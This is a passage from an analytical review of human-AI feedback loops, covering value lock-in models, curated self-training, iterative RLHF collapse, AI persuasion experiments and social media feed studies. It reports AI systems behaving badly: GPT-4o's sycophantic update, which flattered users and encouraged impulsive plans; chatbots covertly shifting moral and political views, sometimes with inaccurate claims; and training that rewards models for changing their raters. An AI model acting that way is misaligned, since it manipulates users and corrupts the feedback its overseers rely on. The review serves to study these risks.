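The AI could do some of the correcting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trains a model to update its beliefs on new evidence but not on evidence that has only been passed along again. This reduced the amplification in a simulated feedback loop.

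### An adviser with its own evidence

Real AI systems can learn from sources other than their users' opinions, such as scientific data or checked proofs. Qiu and colleagues list such learning and human fact-checking among the forces that could prevent lock-in, but leave open how these forces would interact with the loop.

In their general equations, the adviser already takes its own measurements, and the threshold stays the same. Even much better measurements would not change it, as long as the adviser's evidence accumulates steadily while the echo grows exponentially. Good evidence at the start would make the final belief more accurate, but the same evidence would have much less effect later. Suppose that after 100 rounds at g = 1.1, with 100 people and equal trust in both directions, the adviser makes a discovery worth 10,000 measurements, as many as the population has made so far. The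 adviser's view would eventually move less than 1% of the way towards the new result. An adviser that could recognise its old confidence as an echo and start again would do much better, but the model doesn't allow for that.

### When trust falls as the group grows

In a footnote, Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding from the threshold that lock-in is almost certain for a chatbot with millions of users, because people give less weight to each person's opinion in a larger group. They suggest that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends.

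The objection is stronger than a footnote suggests. If the adviser averages people's confidence instead of adding it up, then a = 1/(N − 1) and the loop strength is b, regardless of the number of people. Lock-in then requires people to trust the adviser's stated confidence more than their own. Lock-in therefore depends heavily on whether an AI system becomes more confident when more people repeat the same view, and whether its users accept that confidence. Qiu and colleagues do not estimate a or b for any real system.

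In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which the AI averages people's beliefs. Each person starts with one piece of evidence and receives no more. People then repeatedly adopt a weighted average of other people's beliefs and the AI's output, while the AI trains on their current beliefs. Nobody's confidence grows, and the population always reaches a consensus. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this consensus with a fair average of all the evidence and with the consensus people would reach without AI.

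In their equations, the loop can help or harm. Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority, people are five times as likely to have ties to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, and everyone gives the AI a weight of 20%. The majority should then have 67% of the influence on the consensus. In this example, a fast AI keeps 10% of its previous output at each update, and a slow one keeps 90%.

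| Situation | Majority's influence, fast AI | Majority's influence, slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 76% |
| AI trained on everyone equally | 72% | 69% |
| AI trained 90% on the majority | 81% | 86% |

An AI trained on everyone equally corrects some of the majority's excess influence. One that updates slowly corrects more, because it stays closer to the evidence people had before they influenced one another. If the training data favour the majority, slow updating preserves that bias.

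Developers rarely know exactly how divided a society is or how much each group relies on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the AI updates too quickly, essentially no fixed mix of training data produces a better consensus than having no AI across the full range of possibilities they consider. With slow enough updating, some mixes do. They also find that separate advisers, each trained on the group with first-hand knowledge of a topic, always improve on having no adviser.

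Slow updating has the opposite effect in Tomašev and colleagues' model and leaves users further behind. The results differ because Acemoglu and colleagues assume a fixed truth and evidence that all arrives at the start, which makes an old picture of people's beliefs valuable. When conditions keep changing, an old picture holds people back.

### Beliefs without an agreed truth

Qiu and colleagues intend their hypothesis to cover values. They write that where there is no objective truth, a population may converge on harmful beliefs, such as support for slavery. In a summary for general readers, they use "value lock-in" for the entrenchment of both false and harmful beliefs. But their theorem assumes a correct answer and measurements scattered around it, and many moral questions may have neither.

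The model applies most directly to the factual beliefs behind moral views. If a population locks in a low estimate of how much caged hens suffer, it may also keep accepting cages, even though nobody's values have changed.

For values, one could replace the truth with the view people would reach by reflecting on their own, without the AI. Each person's experiences and doubts would then serve as the measurements. A strong loop would keep the population near its early average while people's private reflection moves away from it, much as it did with the hens' broken bones. One can identify this stall by comparison with the no-AI baseline, without deciding which view is right.

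This interpretation also has a problem, because moral arguments often don't add up the way measurements do in the model. Each measurement has a fixed weight, and many weak ones outweigh a few good ones, but a single moral argument can persuade someone that a consideration they had relied on for years was irrelevant. If people can still recognise such an argument after hearing the opposite view thousands of times, a population could abandon a belief that the model treats as permanent.

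## Can a small early preference end up as everyone's?

In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, people converge because they trust an adviser too much. People could also converge without trusting anyone, just by choosing the model outputs they like. Developers increasingly train image and text generators on earlier outputs that users picked, shared or edited, a practice known as curated self-training. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues model this process with users whose preferences also change. In their equations, a slight preference can grow until the model offers nothing else, but their proofs and experiments support a narrower conclusion.

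### From picks to training data

Each round has four steps:

1. The current model produces a batch of candidates.
2. Users pick from the batch. If the batch is large, an option's share of the picks is proportional to its share of the batch times exp(τ × its value to users).
3. Developers train the next model on the picks, sometimes mixed with reference data, which comes from outside the loop.
4. Users' preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the average of the new model's outputs.

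Here τ sets how sharply users choose, as β did in the reward-model formula, and β is now the drift rate. If picks make up a share η of the training data, an option's share of the next model's outputs is

new share = (1 − η) × (reference share) + η × (share of picks)

Suppose that when users ask a model about caging hens, it answers half the time that cages are wrong and half the time that they are acceptable. Users value the first answer at 0.55 and the second at 0.45. With τ = 2, they would pick "wrong" in 55% of side-by-side comparisons. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and that all the training data comes from users' picks.

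In the first round, users pick the answer "wrong" 55% of the time, so the next model gives that answer 55% of the time. Users still have the same slight preference in the second round, but more of the answers they choose from are now "wrong", so they pick it 60% of the time, and the share keeps growing as the process repeats.

| Round | Model answers "wrong" | Users pick "wrong" side by side | Model answers "wrong" if users never change |
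|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| 4 | 71% | 58% | 69% |
| 6 | 83% | 62% | 77% |
| 8 | 93% | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 98% | 72% | 88% |

The last column shows the case that Ferbach and colleagues studied in 2024, where preferences stay fixed. They showed that repeated picking works like a hidden form of preference training, steering the model towards whatever users value most. Users in that column are still split 55 to 45, although the model is moving towards giving only one answer. When preferences drift, one answer takes over in about half as many rounds, and the split among users changes too.

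Users never become unanimous, however. In the long run, they would still pick "acceptable" in 12% of side-by-side comparisons, but the model no longer gives that answer, so the comparison never comes up. A researcher who looked only at the picks would see complete agreement.

Starting with an even smaller preference makes little difference. If users picked "wrong" only 50.5% of the time at first, the takeover would come about eight rounds later.

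### The model can have the head start

A view that most users slightly prefer can still lose if the model expresses it too rarely at the start. Suppose the model initially answers "wrong" only 30% of the time, and everything else is as before. Users favour that answer, so its share rises for four rounds, to 38%. Meanwhile, they mostly read that cages are acceptable, and their preference drifts that way. In the fourth round they start to favour "acceptable", and by the thirteenth the model answers "wrong" less than 4% of the time.

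This may be the more worrying case for a society in the middle of a moral change. A model trained on decades of text would probably start with the older view in the majority, even if its users had begun to abandon it.

Variety can survive where users don't notice it. Wei and colleagues prove that picking cannot favor one of two options with identical features, so neither drives out the other. If users cared only about the verdict on cages, answers that condemned them because of suffering could coexist with answers that condemned them on religious grounds. If users also cared about the reasons, one kind would tend to take over.

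### What the proofs cover

With only user-picked data, Wei and colleagues prove that every option has a resting point where the model produces only that option and users' preferences match it. They also prove that the system moves to an option's resting point if that option has a sufficient head start, but the head start has to be very large. If the options have nothing in common, one of them must already make up more than seven-eighths of the outputs, and users' preferences must already be close to it. The theorem is therefore better evidence that a takeover is hard to reverse than that a small preference causes one. The evidence that a small preference can cause a takeover comes from running the equations, as in the hens example.

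Their second result is that with enough reference data, the process has a single resting point, which it reaches from any start. The proof requires

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ)

L_p and L_w are upper limits on how strongly a change in the model or in users' preferences can affect the next round. They grow extremely fast with τ. At τ = 5, the value used in the main experiments, the result applies only if picks make up no more than about one ten-billionth of the training data. The experiment meant to illustrate the result used 10%, a billion times as much.

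The condition is much stricter than it needs to be, though. For two options and large batches, a direct calculation (not in the paper) shows that there is a single resting point whenever

η < 2/(2 + τ)

This allows picks to make up 50% of the data at τ = 2 and 29% at τ = 5. With ten equally distinct options and an even reference mix, a second resting point first appears at about 43% when τ = 5, so the conclusion probably holds at the experiment's settings even though the theorem doesn't cover them.

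### Aeroplanes, cats and frogs

In the main experiment, Wei and colleagues used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and frogs. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 images, simulated users picked 5,000 of them, and the model trained further on a set of 5,000. An image classifier identified what each picture showed, which determined how much the users valued it.

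When the users favoured aeroplanes and all the training data came from their picks, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the outputs to more than 95%. When the users favoured cats, cats came to dominate the outputs instead. In both cases, all the classes stayed close to their original shares when 90% of the training data came from the original, evenly mixed pictures.

The first pair of runs shows that curated self-training can collapse a real generator. But the favoured class did not start out more common in the outputs, and users valued aeroplanes at 1 and everything else at 0. The experiment therefore tests whether a total preference can take over a model, not whether a small early one can.

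It also provides little evidence about how people change. The drift rate was 0.01, so preferences could move at most 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of the way towards the model's outputs in 20 rounds. Users who started out wanting only aeroplanes could hardly move further towards them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the shift in outputs did not come from changes in preferences.

In the same appendix, raising the drift rate to 0.3 slowed the takeover. The model's early outputs were still mixed, so they weakened the users' preference for aeroplanes and made their picks less one-sided. As aeroplanes became more common in the outputs, that preference strengthened again and the concentration resumed. Users whose preferences change quickly can therefore delay a takeover if they start with a stronger preference than the model's outputs reflect, whereas in the hens example they speed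 it up.

The runs with 90% outside data are weak evidence for a single resting point. Whatever the users picked, each class made up between 9% and 19% of every training set, so the two models had to look similar. The two groups of users still differed, because each kept at least 82% of its original preference, one for aeroplanes and the other for cats. It would have taken many more rounds to see whether the users converged as well.

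Real models also responded much more slowly than the equations imply. At τ = 5, the equations predict that aeroplanes will go from 10% to 94% in a single round. With a weaker preference, τ = 1, they predict 94% after five rounds, but the real classes stayed close to balanced. This may be partly because a model learns only some of each new mixture. Picking half of a batch also limits how selective users can be, at least if they cannot pick the same image twice. A weak preference, which takes over more slowly in the equations, may never take over in a real generator, or not within any period that matters.

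Other models gave similar results under strong preferences. After ten rounds, about 59% of the images from a second image generator were of aeroplanes, with almost no difference between three repetitions. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was writing sports news more than 90% of the time after ten rounds with users who wanted sports. None of these experiments involved human participants or moral questions.

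### Paying for variety

If reference data can prevent a takeover, developers need to know how much of it to buy and what kind. Wei and colleagues give a method for finding the cheapest mix that keeps chosen classes above a minimum share. They tested it with users who wanted aeroplanes, setting a minimum share of 8% each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They assigned each class a cost per picture, from 1 for aeroplanes to 30 for frogs.

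| Reference data | Share of training data from picks | Cost per round | Lowest share of a protected class after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even mix | 20% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mix | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix cost a third less than the even mix that met the target, and 7% more than the even mix that missed it. Reference data makes up a third of the training data, and each protected class makes up about 24% of the reference data, so each class gets about 8% of the training data even if no user ever picks it. This minimum doesn't depend on how preferences move or on whether there is a single resting point.

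Most of the saving comes from leaving birds, cats, deer and dogs out of the designed mix, because nobody asked to protect them. With picks held at 20% of the training data, a designed mix would cost 46,378, so relying more on picks saves only another 5%.

The method also assumes that a model reproduces the mixture it trains on. GPT-2 did not, even when trained entirely on an even mix. Wei and colleagues raised the planned share of world news to compensate, but world news still reached only 14.0%, below the 15% target, and the cost was higher than with either even mix.

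For moral views, someone would have to list in advance the ones worth protecting. A view that nobody has thought of yet cannot be on the list, and old texts contain no examples of it. The method could preserve known minority positions while letting a new one disappear.

Reference data can also cause a stall. When there is a single resting point, it depends on the reference mix and the model's settings, not on users' original preferences. In the hens example, suppose three-quarters of the training data comes from older writing, in which 20% of answers call cages wrong. The model settles at 16%, and users end up picking "wrong" in 21% of comparisons, even if they were nearly unanimous against cages at the start. Old data protects variety here only by pulling everyone back towards the opinions of the people who wrote it.

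### When only the AI system changes

A training loop can go wrong even if nobody's preferences change. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies repeated RLHF with fixed human preferences, where developers retrain the reward model each round on comparisons of the language model's latest answers.

A reward model's score is the true value of an answer plus an error. Training optimizes the whole score, including the error, so it pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates, especially unfamiliar ones. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the language model is producing other overrated answers. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse, in which the system drifts away from what people want while their preferences stay the same.

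They trace the problem to a missing term. A change in the language model affects its future reward directly, and also indirectly, because its new answers alter the data used to train the next reward model. Standard training ignores the indirect effect. Their fix adds an approximation of this effect, lowering the scores of answers that the reward model overrates and raising the scores of those it underrates.

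In a simulation with a known true value, standard training failed to reach the best answer when the reward model was a small neural network. Using a larger network or keeping all the past training data mostly solved the problem, but keeping only the latest 500 examples did not reliably help. Retraining therefore leads to collapse only when the reward model is too simple or forgets too much.

Gauthier and colleagues also tested the remedy on a language model with about a billion parameters, using a frozen copy of the model in place of people. Another model judged answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Leaving out ties, the corrected model beat the standard one 63% of the time when the correction used the frozen copy directly, and 55% when it estimated the errors from successive reward models. These results show an improvement over standard training, but don't establish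 that the standard model had collapsed.

The second version of the remedy could behave quite differently if people's values changed. In its simplest form, it adds a bonus to answers whose predicted reward has risen since the previous retraining. When preferences are fixed, such a rise means that the reward model had underrated the answer, but if they change, it could equally mean that the system had persuaded its raters. The bonus would then extend the trend, much as a forecasting assistant does, and could reward the system for changing people, as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation.

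### When only people change

In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model of AI-edited posts, the reverse happens. The AI system never retrains, so its bias stays fixed while people's opinions move. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the final shift in average opinion is the system's one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)s)

where λ is the weight people give to their original opinion and s is how far each edit moves a post towards the system's neutral point. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the final shift was almost three times the one-off bias. With λ = 0.5 it would have been slightly smaller than the one-off bias, and with λ = 0.05 more than six times as large. Whether a small bias grows therefore depends mostly on how firmly people hold on to their own views.

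Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated opinions about abortion on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the editing bias they had measured in one of Google's Gemma models. When 60% of users let the model edit their posts, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This ratio can be large even when opinion has moved little. The shift was greatest when the population was almost evenly divided and the model favoured the minority.

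This distortion isn't lock-in, because the simulated people always give some weight to their original opinions. If the editing stopped, average opinion would return to its earlier path. A permanent change would require those original opinions to change too, which could happen if young people formed their first views from edited posts.

Asking a model for its opinion on a topic may not reveal how its edits change posts about that topic. Across models and topics, stated opinions and the direction of edits were only moderately correlated (r = 0.41). For example, the models' stated opinions of atheism were favourable, but their edits tended to make posts about it more negative.

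A company can also create a bias with a single instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on the social network X in which the chatbot Grok explains other people's posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported the view in pro-life posts more often than in pro-choice posts, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The gap was no longer statistically significant once they removed an instruction that told Grok, among other things, to challenge mainstream narratives.

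## Do real people and real systems behave as the simulations assume?

The simulations assume that AI systems can change people, and most also assume that developers then train AI systems on data from the people who have changed. Researchers have tested the first assumption in many controlled experiments, mostly on political opinions. There is much less evidence for the second, and very little for the full loop.

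### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest set of experiments, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, models told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

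*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters, on ten British policy questions. The AI systems moved attitudes by about 14 points compared with a neutral chat, and the debaters moved them by about 8. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

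The effects on behaviour followed a similar pattern. In another of their experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while professional canvassers persuaded people to give an extra 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

These figures don't fit the rule in Tomašev and colleagues' model, where a user without an assistant loses a fixed share of any such shift at each step. A rate that left 40% after one month would leave about 0.01% after ten. A rate that left 14% after ten months, roughly what the later study found, would leave 82% after one. The two studies used different models and topics, but the mismatch is large. It would be more realistic to assume that most of a shift fades within weeks and a small part lasts. That small part could matter a great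 deal if repeated conversations add to it, but neither study tested this.

Much of the change was probably in factual beliefs rather than values. In both studies, conversations with more checkable factual claims were more persuasive, and in the 2026 study inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. In the 2025 study, models told to reframe an issue in moral terms were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade.

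There is little evidence that knowing more about the user makes an AI much more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 knew a participant's age, politics and other basic details, the odds that the participant moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with these details than without them, but the *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that finding because of a calculation error (P was 0.07, not 0.04). In the much larger 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added less than half a point on average.

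Tomašev and colleagues expect an assistant that fits its user closely to have more influence. These experiments neither confirm nor refute that, because the models had only a few facts about each person rather than months of conversation history.

### From opinions to moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined judgments closer to moral values than opinions on school uniforms or policy proposals are. In the study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

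The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. The 47 people who returned two weeks later had lowered their high ratings from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 by the follow-up. Twenty-six of them also had low ratings, which rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant.

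One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low ratings tend to move on a second attempt anyway. The control ratings averaged about 5.4, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out among them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a larger experiment with the direction chosen at random would be more convincing.

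When the chatbot argued for leniency, participants judged the acts less immoral but did not significantly reduce the punishment they wanted. A lasting change in values would probably affect both.

Other experiments test moral advice on a single dilemma. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice given before participants judged what was right swayed them whether or not it came with an argument. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), however, AI advice with reasons influenced moral judgements about as much as social pressure from other people, and unexplained advice had less effect. Both results show people adopting an answer to one case, which is a much smaller effect than a change in their moral values.

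### Writing with an assistant

An assistant can also change people's views while they write with it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) showed this with 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments with 2,582 people on other topics, including standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions.

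*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI assistant suggested phrases favouring one side of an issue, which writers could accept by pressing a key. Participants' attitudes moved towards that side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of writers in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggestions. A plain list of the same arguments had a weaker effect.

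In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, people can prevent lock-in by trusting the AI less. This result suggests that a warning may not be enough to make them do so. The experiments did not measure whether the new attitudes lasted.

An assistant may change what people write without changing what they think. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a language model. Essays by people who used the model heavily were nearly 70% more likely to take a neutral position. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the model, so heavy users may already have cared less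 about the question.

A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and asked three language models to revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' revisions changed the essays' meaning slightly, in many directions. The models' revisions changed it more, and mostly in the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

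Both results matter for the feedback loop because developers train models on what people write, not on what they privately believe. If millions of people let an assistant soften their arguments, the next model could learn from text that makes the public appear more neutral than it is. The simulations of Tomašev and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues omit this effect because their assistants learn what users actually value or believe.

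### What developers learn from their users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

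OpenAI's testing made the problem worse. Before releasing an update, the company gives it to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those for the existing version. These users liked the flattering model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released it. Krueger and colleagues had warned that tests like this can act as an outer loop that favours systems for their effect on users.

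OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. None of the main simulations includes a developer who notices a problem and undoes the change that caused it. But this problem was obvious, and a slow change in users' values would be much harder to notice.

The episode shows that a major developer has trained a model on its users' approval, but not that earlier models had changed what those users approved of. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues that provides a possible link between the two. Flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and also made them trust and prefer the AI more. The same answers could therefore both change a user's attitude and earn a better rating for the next round of training.

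The timing also makes a loop possible. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, or about one every ten weeks. A persuasive conversation would probably still have some effect after ten weeks, when the company might be collecting new ratings.

### One circuit of the loop in the laboratory

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a bias from people to a model and back to people. Their main experiment had three stages:

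1. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants gave that answer 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgements. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. Fifty new participants judged sets of faces and saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. Their initial answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's view of that set, went from 49.9% "more sad" at baseline to 56.3% on average, and to 61.4% in the last block of trials.

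The bias did not grow when Glickman and Sharot replaced the classifier with people. Participants who disagreed with the classifier changed their answer 33% of the time, compared with 11% when they disagreed with another person. The label also mattered, since participants who saw other people's answers but believed they came from an AI changed their own 32% of the time.

The classifier amplified the bias because the human judgements were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time, because always giving the more common answer was the best way to predict them. Moral choices are also noisy, as Keswani and colleagues found when they repeatedly asked people who should receive a kidney.

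These numbers can be roughly compared with the coin example from performative prediction, though the paper does not make this calculation. The classifier's lean of 15 points gave participants a lean of 6 points on average and 11 by the end, so the feedback strength ε was between about 0.4 and 0.75. Because ε was below 1, retraining would converge if each new model reproduced the lean in its training data, as in the coin example. But this classifier multiplied the lean by five, so a full circuit from training data to participants doubled the lean on average and almost quadrupled it by the last block. If every later circuit did the same, the bias would keep growing until it reached a ceiling.

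Glickman and Sharot never trained a second classifier on the new participants' answers, so what would happen after the first circuit is unknown. People also corrected themselves when they worked alone. In the first group, the share of "more sad" answers fell from 57% in the first block to 52% in the rest.

The same process can improve people's judgement. When participants judged the direction of moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while a biased one shifted their estimates towards its bias. Participants noticed that the accurate algorithm influenced them but underestimated the influence of the biased one, which was about as strong.

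A further experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, which produced white men 85% of the time when asked for a financial manager. After seeing such images, participants more often picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. Social stereotypes like this are closer to moral judgements than judgements about sad faces are, but participants were still judging who does a job, not what is right.

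### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in ordinary use. The WildChat dataset contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over 12 months, through a website other than ChatGPT's own. They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and grouped them by similarity into a tree, with general themes at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. They picked out the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden.

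Their main measure, lineage diversity, compares random pairs of concepts from users' messages. If T is the number of concepts in the tree and B is the size of the smallest branch that contains both members of a pair, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

The score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. Because the formula averages T/B before taking the logarithm, close matches affect the score far more than distant ones. In a tree of a million concepts, one identical pair in every thousand would lower the score from 1 to 0.5, even if all the other pairs were unrelated. A few fashionable topics or recycled prompts could therefore lower the score substantially. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations with heavily repeated openings, which would have reduced this problem but may not have eliminated it.

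Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. Both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell with both models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of tasks from one model to the other, but note that this would not easily explain the difference in value-laden concepts.

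They then used a regression kink design to test whether model updates affected the diversity of value-laden concepts. This method fits a trend on each side of a date and checks whether the slope changes abruptly there. Gradual influences, such as a shift in who uses the site, should bend the trend slowly, so a sharp bend on the day of an update suggests that the update caused it. The data covered three updates, and diversity turned downwards at all three. For the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, however, only one of the five alternative measures showed a significant fall, and one showed a rise that was almost significant.

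A kink in the trend can have other causes. A new version may write differently, refuse different requests or be better at some tasks, so people may change what they ask. Diversity could then fall on the day of the update even if the developers had used no data from users. The method shows at most that a new model changed the conversations, not that it did so because it had learned from people influenced by an earlier model. Unrelated events at about the same time could also bend the trend, which is why Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence.

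To check whether the updates had simply attracted different users, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually and controlled for time, language and other factors. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The six measures overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent measures would be.

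Even a clear result would be evidence about what people discuss, not necessarily about their views. Someone who asks about abortion every day for a year lowers the diversity of concepts in their conversations without necessarily changing their view, and someone who changes sides may use the same concepts as before.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Qiu and colleagues propose randomised experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Researchers have already run large randomised experiments on social media feeds, and the results suggest that an algorithm can change what people see without changing what they think.

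*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes two experiments on Facebook and Instagram users. Nyhan and colleagues showed people less content from politically like-minded sources, and Guess and colleagues showed people less reshared content. Neither change made opinions measurably less polarised. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a field experiment by Levy in which the news people saw on social media did affect their hostility towards the other party.

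*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment on X in which researchers randomly assigned active users to a chronological feed or the platform's own selection for seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the platform's selection became more conservative in some of their political opinions. Users who moved the other way did not become less conservative, partly because they had started to follow conservative activists while on the platform's feed and kept following them after the switch. Neither move affected party loyalty or hostility between parties.

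Switching the algorithm off does not restore the baseline, because its effects remain in the list of accounts a person follows. Most of the simulations lack this form of memory. A simulation that estimates the no-AI baseline by turning the assistant off halfway through would need to allow for these lasting effects.

Feeds can also be designed to reduce polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking methods, four of them designed for this purpose, on 9,386 users in 2024. It reports that polarisation fell without a loss of engagement.

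Experiments that randomise individuals may miss effects on a whole population. The 2026 analysis of X found that a chronological feed made debate on the platform consistently less segregated, although the earlier experiment had found no effect on individuals' polarisation. The null results therefore put an upper limit on how much a feed changes one person over a few weeks or months, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when everyone's feed changes at once.

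### Which settings now have numbers

The experiments give a rough range for a few of the quantities that the simulations depend on.

| Quantity | Measured range | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect of one conversation | 8 to 14 points out of 100 | The effect of an assistant that nobody has told to persuade |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 36–42% after one month, about 14% after five to ten months | Whether repeated conversations add up |
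| Feedback strength ε | About 0.4 to 0.75 for judging faces | Its size for moral views |
| Time between updates | About ten weeks for GPT-4o | How much each update depends on users' ratings |

Influence strength (α) is harder to estimate. If someone starts at 50 and a chatbot argues for 100, a 13-point shift covers about a quarter of the distance, and the 2 points that last cover 4%. Tomašev and colleagues' default of 0.1 lies between the two, but a step in their model doesn't represent a fixed amount of time. The chatbots also argued for positions the researchers had chosen, whereas the assistants in the model pull users towards the users' own past values. Testing that kind of pull would require an assistant that people had already used for months.

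Several other settings remain guesses, including the two trust weights in the lock-in model. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment changed their answers more often for an AI than for another person, but that does not give a value for either weight. Predicting whether one option will take over in Wei and colleagues' model requires the share of the training signal that comes from users' ratings, which OpenAI does not report. Every user's lag in Tomašev and colleagues' model depends on how quickly people revise their moral views through their own experience, but none of the experiments measured this.

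## How far can language models stand in for people whose values change?

When there are no experiments on people, some researchers use language models to simulate them. If the simulated population converges, the cause may be the feedback loop, the agents' conversations with one another, or just the language model used to simulate them. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the model often accounts for much of the change.

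### Agreeing with both sides of a question

In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents debate the ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every part. They chose this puzzle because no scientific fact settles it. In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion and the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. Opinions lay on a seven-point scale and moved by at most one step at a time. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, played the agents in separate runs.

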